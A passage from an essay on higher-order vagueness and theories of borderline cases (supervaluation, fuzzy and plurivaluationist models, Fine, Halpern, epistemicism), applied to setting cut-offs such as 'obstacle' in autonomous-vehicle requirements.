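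Repeating the "definitely" operator turns this into a hierarchy. *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness* (Cobreros, 2011) uses a semantics in which the set of admissible precisifications can differ from one precisification to another. Suppose that each cut-off for "obstacle" admits all cut-offs within 5 cm of it, so that the 10 cm cut-off admits those from 5 to 15 cm. Judged from the 10 cm cut-off, a block is an obstacle if it is at least 10 cm high, definitely an obstacle if it is at least 15 cm high, and definitely definitely an obstacle if it is at least 20 cm high. Each further "definitely" raises the required height by 5 cm, so a block 1 m high is an obstacle with eighteen "definitely"s in front, but not with nineteen.

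*Tolerance and higher-order vagueness* (2017) treats "definitely" in a similar spirit, as an intensifier that shifts a word's range along a scale.

### Fara's argument from gap principles

If some statements are neither true nor false, it is easy to explain why nobody notices a sharp change from obstacles to non-obstacles. Borderline cases lie in between, so a block that is definitely an obstacle is never next to one that is definitely not, which is called a gap principle. But the change from "definitely an obstacle" to "not definitely an obstacle" looks just as smooth, so the same explanation requires a gap principle for "definitely an obstacle", another for "definitely definitely an obstacle", and so on.

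Delia Graff Fara, in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), argued that a supporter of truth-value gaps cannot accept all these principles. Besides the principles, the argument uses the rule that anyone who has established A may infer "definitely A". Following Cobreros's layout, take blocks from 200 mm down to 1 mm in steps of 1 mm:

1. The 1 mm sheet is not an obstacle, so by the rule it is definitely not an obstacle.
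2. By the gap principle for "obstacle", the 2 mm block is therefore not definitely an obstacle.
3. By the rule, the 2 mm block is definitely not definitely an obstacle. By the gap principle for "definitely an obstacle", the 3 mm block is not definitely definitely an obstacle.
4. Each repetition moves up by 1 mm and adds one "definitely". At the top, the 200 mm block is not an obstacle with 199 "definitely"s in front.
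5. But the 200 mm block is an obstacle, and 199 uses of the rule give exactly the statement that step 4 denies.

The rule holds on the global definition of validity, where an argument has to preserve supertruth. Cobreros instead uses *regional* validity, which considers only the cut-offs that a given cut-off admits, and the rule then fails. Every cut-off admitted from 10 cm makes a 15 cm block an obstacle, but from the admitted cut-off of 15 cm, "definitely an obstacle" begins only at 20 cm. All the gap principles are true in this model, so Fara's contradiction doesn't arise. However, a 20 cm block is "definitely definitely" an obstacle but doesn't qualify for a third "definitely", and the model still contains two exact numbers, the 10 cm starting point and the 5 cm distance.

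A team that writes "the admissible cut-offs are 5 to 15 cm" into a specification gives up the second gap principle instead. A 150 mm block is then definitely an obstacle, while a 149 mm block is definitely not a definite obstacle. This is an odd claim about the English word "obstacle", but it is acceptable in a specification.

### Doubts about the hierarchy

Some philosophers think the endless series of borderline regions is a mistake. Wright traces its appeal partly to a comparison with words whose rules leave gaps. If "pearl" applies to anything made by an oyster that has a certain composition and appearance, and does not apply to anything without that composition and appearance, then neither rule covers artificial pearls. In a row of real pearls, artificial pearls and plastic beads, both changes are abrupt, whereas no change is abrupt in a row of colour patches from red to orange. The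 obvious explanation is that the borderline region between red and orange has borderline regions of its own. Wright rejects this explanation, partly because Wright thinks ordinary words do not get their borderline cases from missing rules, as "pearl" does in the example.

A word in a specification does resemble "pearl". If the labelling guide states that "obstacle" applies at 15 cm and above and doesn't apply below 5 cm, the borderline cases have exact limits because the guide sets them. Higher-order vagueness returns only if the guide defines those limits in ordinary words, such as "clearly astride".

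Ciucci and colleagues report a more practical doubt from Mark Sainsbury, that the important question is which cases are definitely true and which definitely false, and borderline cases of "borderline" don't help to answer it. Sainsbury thinks that vague words have no boundaries of any order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox, he compares belonging to a vague category to being drawn towards a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole.

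Timothy Williamson accepts that "definitely" can be vague, and uses this against supervaluation. He argues that if it is vague, supertruth lacks properties that truth should have, and so can't be truth.

Usage is inconclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness reports the observation that speakers never discuss borderline borderline cases, and the reply that they also avoid saying "million million", though the phrase is meaningful. It also cites evidence from Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. An annotator who never presses the "borderline" button may therefore be using the language correctly.

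### Vague theories and artefacts of the model

One reply is to describe the middle region in language that is itself vague. Michael Tye does this for three-valued logic and Rosanna Keefe for supervaluation, where "admissible" becomes a vague word. The theory then has no sharp boundary. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* argues that Keefe's theory still runs into paradoxes at higher orders of vagueness. A specification has a problem before those orders are reached, because two testers who disagree about whether a cut-off of 15.2 cm is admissible will run different checks, and the requirement rules out neither check.

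Stewart Shapiro replies that sharp lines are artefacts of the model, and Ciucci and colleagues adopt this reply. A model of the word "tall" is meant to show that borderline cases exist. The exact ends of the borderline region represent nothing in the language, much as the thickness of a line on a map represents nothing on the ground.

This reply comes with a test, because a conclusion shouldn't depend on an artefact. Suppose a vehicle ignores every block up to some height and brakes for everything higher. The table shows whether it meets "brake for obstacles" under three reasonable ranges of cut-offs:

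| Highest block ignored | 4 to 16 cm | 5 to 15 cm | 6 to 14 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | pass | pass | pass |
| 5.5 cm | inconclusive | inconclusive | pass |
| 10 cm | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 14.5 cm | inconclusive | inconclusive | fail |
| 20 cm | fail | fail | fail |

The results for 3, 10 and 20 cm don't depend on the choice of range, so the team can rely on them in a safety report. The other two results depend on which range is chosen. Comparing the ranges is useful to somebody reading a verdict. But if the team makes agreement among all three ranges a condition of the requirement, it gets exactly the results in the "4 to 16 cm" column, so the requirement still has a range with two sharp ends.

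### Many curves and fuzzy edges

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, proposes using many fuzzy models at once, a view called fuzzy plurivaluationism. Smith separates two complaints about sharp lines: that neighbouring cases get very different statuses, and that nothing fixes where the line falls. Degrees of truth address the first complaint, but the second requires several acceptable membership functions, none of them the correct one. Běhounek (2012), in *Plurivaluationistic Models of Vagueness in Logic-based Fuzzy Mathematics*, likewise starts from the thesis that a vague word doesn't determine a unique membership function.

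If the acceptable curves are the straight line and the S-shaped curve, an 8 cm block is an obstacle to degree 0.3 on the straight line and about 0.22 on the S-shaped curve. A requirement with a pass mark of 0.7 allowed a vehicle to ignore blocks up to 8 cm on the straight line and about 8.6 cm on the S-shaped curve. Under Smith's approach, a vehicle that ignores an 8.3 cm block would get no settled verdict because it passes on only one curve, which seems right. But the specification has to list the acceptable curves, and that list is as sharp as any range of cut-offs.

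An interval-valued fuzzy set records the same kind of doubt for each object. If one straight line rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 14 cm and another between 6 and 16 cm, a 10 cm block gets the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. In a type-2 fuzzy set, which Zadeh proposed in the 1970s, the degree is itself fuzzy. For the 10 cm block, 0.5 might be a fully suitable degree, 0.45 half suitable and 0.4 not suitable at all. Rating 0.45 as half suitable then needs its own justification, and a type-3 set would only repeat the problem. The interval version has four endpoints to justify instead of the single line's two, and the type-2 version adds a curve over the degrees.

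If the degrees are vote shares, a second level does not help predict a single vote. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give the general theorem that a probability distribution over probabilities is equivalent to one ordinary probability. If a panel is equally likely to have a share of 0.4 or 0.6 for "pedestrian", the chance that a randomly chosen member says "pedestrian" is 0.5. The spread between possible shares still matters to a team deciding how many annotators to hire.

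### Fine's later account

Fine, whose 1975 paper is the standard argument for supervaluation, has since abandoned the theory. In his 2020 account, vagueness belongs to a range of cases, and no single object is borderline on its own. Someone who walks along the row of blocks from 200 mm to 1 mm must withhold judgement somewhere, but there is no particular block at which they must do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status on this view to the bubble in a spirit level.

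Fine never denies that a given block either is or is not an obstacle, but rejects the conjunction of these claims for every block in the row because it implies a sharp cut-off. To avoid that implication, Fine replaces classical logic and drops the "definitely" operator, so nobody can state the hierarchy of borderline regions.

Williamson objects that the new logic rules out harmless inferences. For example, it doesn't allow us to infer "this person is not a cyclist" from "this person is not both a pedestrian and a cyclist" and "this person is a pedestrian", which is an inference a verification tool makes constantly. The account also gives an annotator nothing to record, because labels apply to individual frames and Fine holds that no individual frame is borderline in itself. It may be the best description of what goes wrong in the sorites series, but I can't see how to write a test from it.

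### Halpern's robot

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) attributes vagueness to imprecise perception and differences between observers. In his example, a robot tastes coffee with a sensor that reads 0 for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, with an error of up to 4 grains. Two cups with equal sugar can give readings one apart, so the robot reports cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. It therefore always reports cups that differ by one grain as equally sweet, and never does so for cups that differ by 28 or more.

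Halpern divides a situation into the objective state (the sugar) and the observer's subjective state (the reading and their cut-off for "sweet"). "Definitely A" means that A holds in every situation with the same objective state. A separate operator represents what the observer reports. Higher-order vagueness then concerns whether the observer would definitely report that something is definitely the case, which a team could test by experiment.

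If a detector counts blocks at least 10 cm tall as obstacles and estimates height to within 1 cm, it reports "obstacle" only when its estimate is at least 11 cm, because the true height could be 1 cm lower. It is certain to report only blocks at least 12 cm tall, because its estimate could be 1 cm too low. The 2 cm margin comes from the sensor's error and would shrink with a better sensor, but the 10 cm threshold does not come from the sensor.

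Halpern objects to fuzzy logic on the grounds that "true to degree .3" is itself a precise claim. He admits that letting observers answer "I'm not prepared to say" leaves a similar question of when they first give that answer.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary but deny that anyone can know where it is. In Williamson's version, speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary, but nobody knows all their dispositions to use the word or how those dispositions determine the boundary.

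The margin-for-error principle explains why we can't find the line by looking at blocks. Suppose a block counts as an obstacle if it is at least 87 mm high. Somebody who calls an 87 mm block an obstacle is right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same of an 86 mm block. Being right by luck isn't knowledge, so people know that a block is an obstacle only if slightly lower blocks are obstacles too. Knowing that one knows requires a further margin.

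In the version Fara defends, the boundary moves with the speaker's interests and never falls between the two blocks the speaker is considering.

Because epistemicism keeps classical logic, an epistemicist can assign ordinary probabilities to where the line falls. If it is equally likely to fall at any of the hundred one-millimetre steps between 50 and 150 mm, each step has a 1% chance. Critics reply that nobody can seriously wonder whether a block has just crossed the line, any more than a person can fear having turned old this morning. Epistemicists answer that someone who bet against every one of the hundred steps would lose one of the bets.

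A more serious difficulty is that the function that maps usage to the boundary must, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, be unknowable as well as unknown, because we could recognise the right function only by checking that it gives the right boundaries. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov compare the idea of a correct but undiscoverable boundary to the claim that a newborn already has a right name before the parents choose one.

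If epistemicism is true, a stipulated cut-off of 100 mm almost certainly differs from the real boundary of "obstacle". This is harmless as long as the specification doesn't present the cut-off as the real boundary.

### Stipulating the line

These replies are meant to explain a word that people already use, and a theory of meaning that invents a boundary misdescribes that word. A requirement serves a different purpose, so specification writers may choose a boundary, provided they state that they chose it.

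According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hrafn Asgeirsson concedes that a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "Is this drunk driving?" in a borderline case. But "Should this count as drunk driving?" is a different question, and someone who knows the purpose of the law can answer it better than others. Likewise, nobody is an expert on whether a 10 cm block is an obstacle, but a chassis engineer can say whether the vehicle should brake for it.

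Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov go further and defend rules whose exact boundary has no justification. A rule with its boundary at 3/4 could equally have had it at 3001/4000. Similarly, if you have to send three different postcards to three people and nobody has told you who gets which, none of the six possible assignments is the correct one, but it is still rational to pick one. They suggest that people accept the sorites premise because they see no reason to choose any particular boundary and wrongly conclude that none can be set.

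The purpose of a rule usually narrows the range of cut-offs that engineers can justify. If a vehicle has 12 cm of ground clearance, its suspension can sink by 3 cm and its height sensor has an error of 1 cm, they can justify a cut-off of 8 cm but not one of 12 cm, which leaves no margin for the suspension or the sensor. Only the choice between 8.0 and 7.9 cm is arbitrary.

The one real argument against publishing an exact cut-off is that people can exploit it. David Lanius holds that vagueness in law is useful only strategically, since drivers who don't know exactly what counts as drunk stay sober to be safe. A manufacturer who knows that the test's cut-off is 8 cm can build a vehicle that ignores everything at 7.9 cm. To prevent this, a team could publish the range from 5 to 15 cm and draw the cut-off at random after the vehicle is finished. If all values in the range are equally likely,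 a vehicle that ignores blocks up to 8 cm would pass with probability 0.7. All laboratories would have to use the same draw, or they could reach different verdicts on the same vehicle.

### Where to put it

Since the line has to be somewhere, a team should consider what happens when a measuring error puts a block on the wrong side of it. With a single cut-off at 10 cm, an error of 1 mm can make the difference between an emergency stop and driving on at full speed. Suppose the vehicle instead ignores blocks below 5 cm, slows down for those from 5 to 15 cm, and stops for anything higher. The philosophical objection still applies, because there are now two sharp lines. But an error at 5 cm causes only a short delay, and an error at 15 cm means the vehicle meets the block at low speed. The team can also calculate where to put the lines from how harmful each error would be, as was done for abstaining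 classifiers.

Basing the boundary on something measurable, or at least easier to see, also helps. "Pedestrian" can't be defined by a measurement such as height, but a braking rule can cover "any person who isn't inside a car, van, lorry or bus", so it still applies when someone gets on a bicycle. The new boundary is no sharper, because someone with one leg out of a parked car is a borderline case. But that classification rarely matters if the vehicle has to keep clear of opening car doors anyway.

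Third, two cut-offs separate the cases that call for opposite actions. With a single cut-off, the highest block the vehicle may ignore is almost the same height as the lowest one it must stop for. With lines at 5 and 15 cm, a height error has to exceed 10 cm before the vehicle ignores a block it should have stopped for. Wang, in *Three-Valued Plurivaluationism of Vague Predicates*, thinks that competent speakers follow a similar rule, extending a word such as "red" from one case to a very similar one only so long as everything they call red remains noticeably different from everything they call not red.

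A wide gap protects only against small errors. The Uber software in Tempe jumped between "vehicle" and "other", and no gap on a scale of height or posture would have prevented that. The specification also needs to define a safe action for inputs in the gap. If it allows any behaviour between 5 and 15 cm, a vehicle may hit a 14 cm block at full speed and still meet the specification. The extra class for inputs too close to call has the same weakness until somebody decides what the vehicle does when it gets that output.

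### The parameters that remain

Each method leaves at least one exact choice to make:

| Method | What stays sharp | Who sets it | On what evidence | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cut-off | the cut-off | specification team | ground clearance, braking distance | yes |
| Membership curve | curve, operators, pass mark | specification team | surveys, or only simplicity | yes, once all three are fixed |
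| Interval or type-2 fuzzy set, several curves | outer curves, or the list of curves | specification team | spread between surveys | yes, with more to fix |
| Signed margin | the constant in each comparison | specification team | physical limits | yes |
| Supervaluation | admissible cut-offs or rules, and the links between words | specification team | usage, labelling guides | yes, may be inconclusive |
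| Kleene's tables | both ends of the middle region | authors of the labelling guide | examples | yes, if annotators agree on the labels |
| Runtime monitor | deadlines, labels of basic statements | specification team, annotators | reaction times, recordings | yes, for given labels |
| Detector score | score and overlap thresholds | developers | calibration data | yes for averages on a dataset |
| Annotators' votes | population, question, quota | dataset builders | the votes | yes, with published votes |
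| Abstaining classifier | cost of abstaining or limit on risk | safety team | accident costs, test recordings | yes, with separate labels |
| Conformal prediction | error rate, what counts as a correct label | developers | calibration examples | yes for averages |
| Fuzzy training loss | operators, weight, final cut-off | developers | accuracy in experiments | only by a separate test |
| Local robustness | radius, list of inputs | verification team | what people can see | yes, where the verifier finishes |
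| Robustness above a confidence level | the confidence level | verification team | bounds for one network | yes, for that network |
| Extra class near boundaries | radius | developers | expected disturbance | yes |
| Limits from human tolerance | significance level, number of answers | experimenters | human experiments | yes, may be inconclusive |
| Strict–tolerant logic | starting cut-off, similarity | specification team | as for a plain cut-off | yes |
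| Halpern's two-part states | each observer's cut-off, sensor error | observers, sensor engineers | repeated measurements | only after fixing the cut-off |
| Vague metalanguage, Fine's later account | nothing stated | nobody | none | no |
| Epistemicism | a line nobody can know | usage | none available | no |

A working system combines several rows, so it has the parameters of all of them. If a monitor takes its labels from annotators' votes and treats people the annotators disagree about as borderline, its verdict depends on the deadline, the wording of the question, the annotators' home country and two quotas, one for "clearly a pedestrian" and one for "clearly not". A team that changes any of these between two software versions can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the vehicle has improved.
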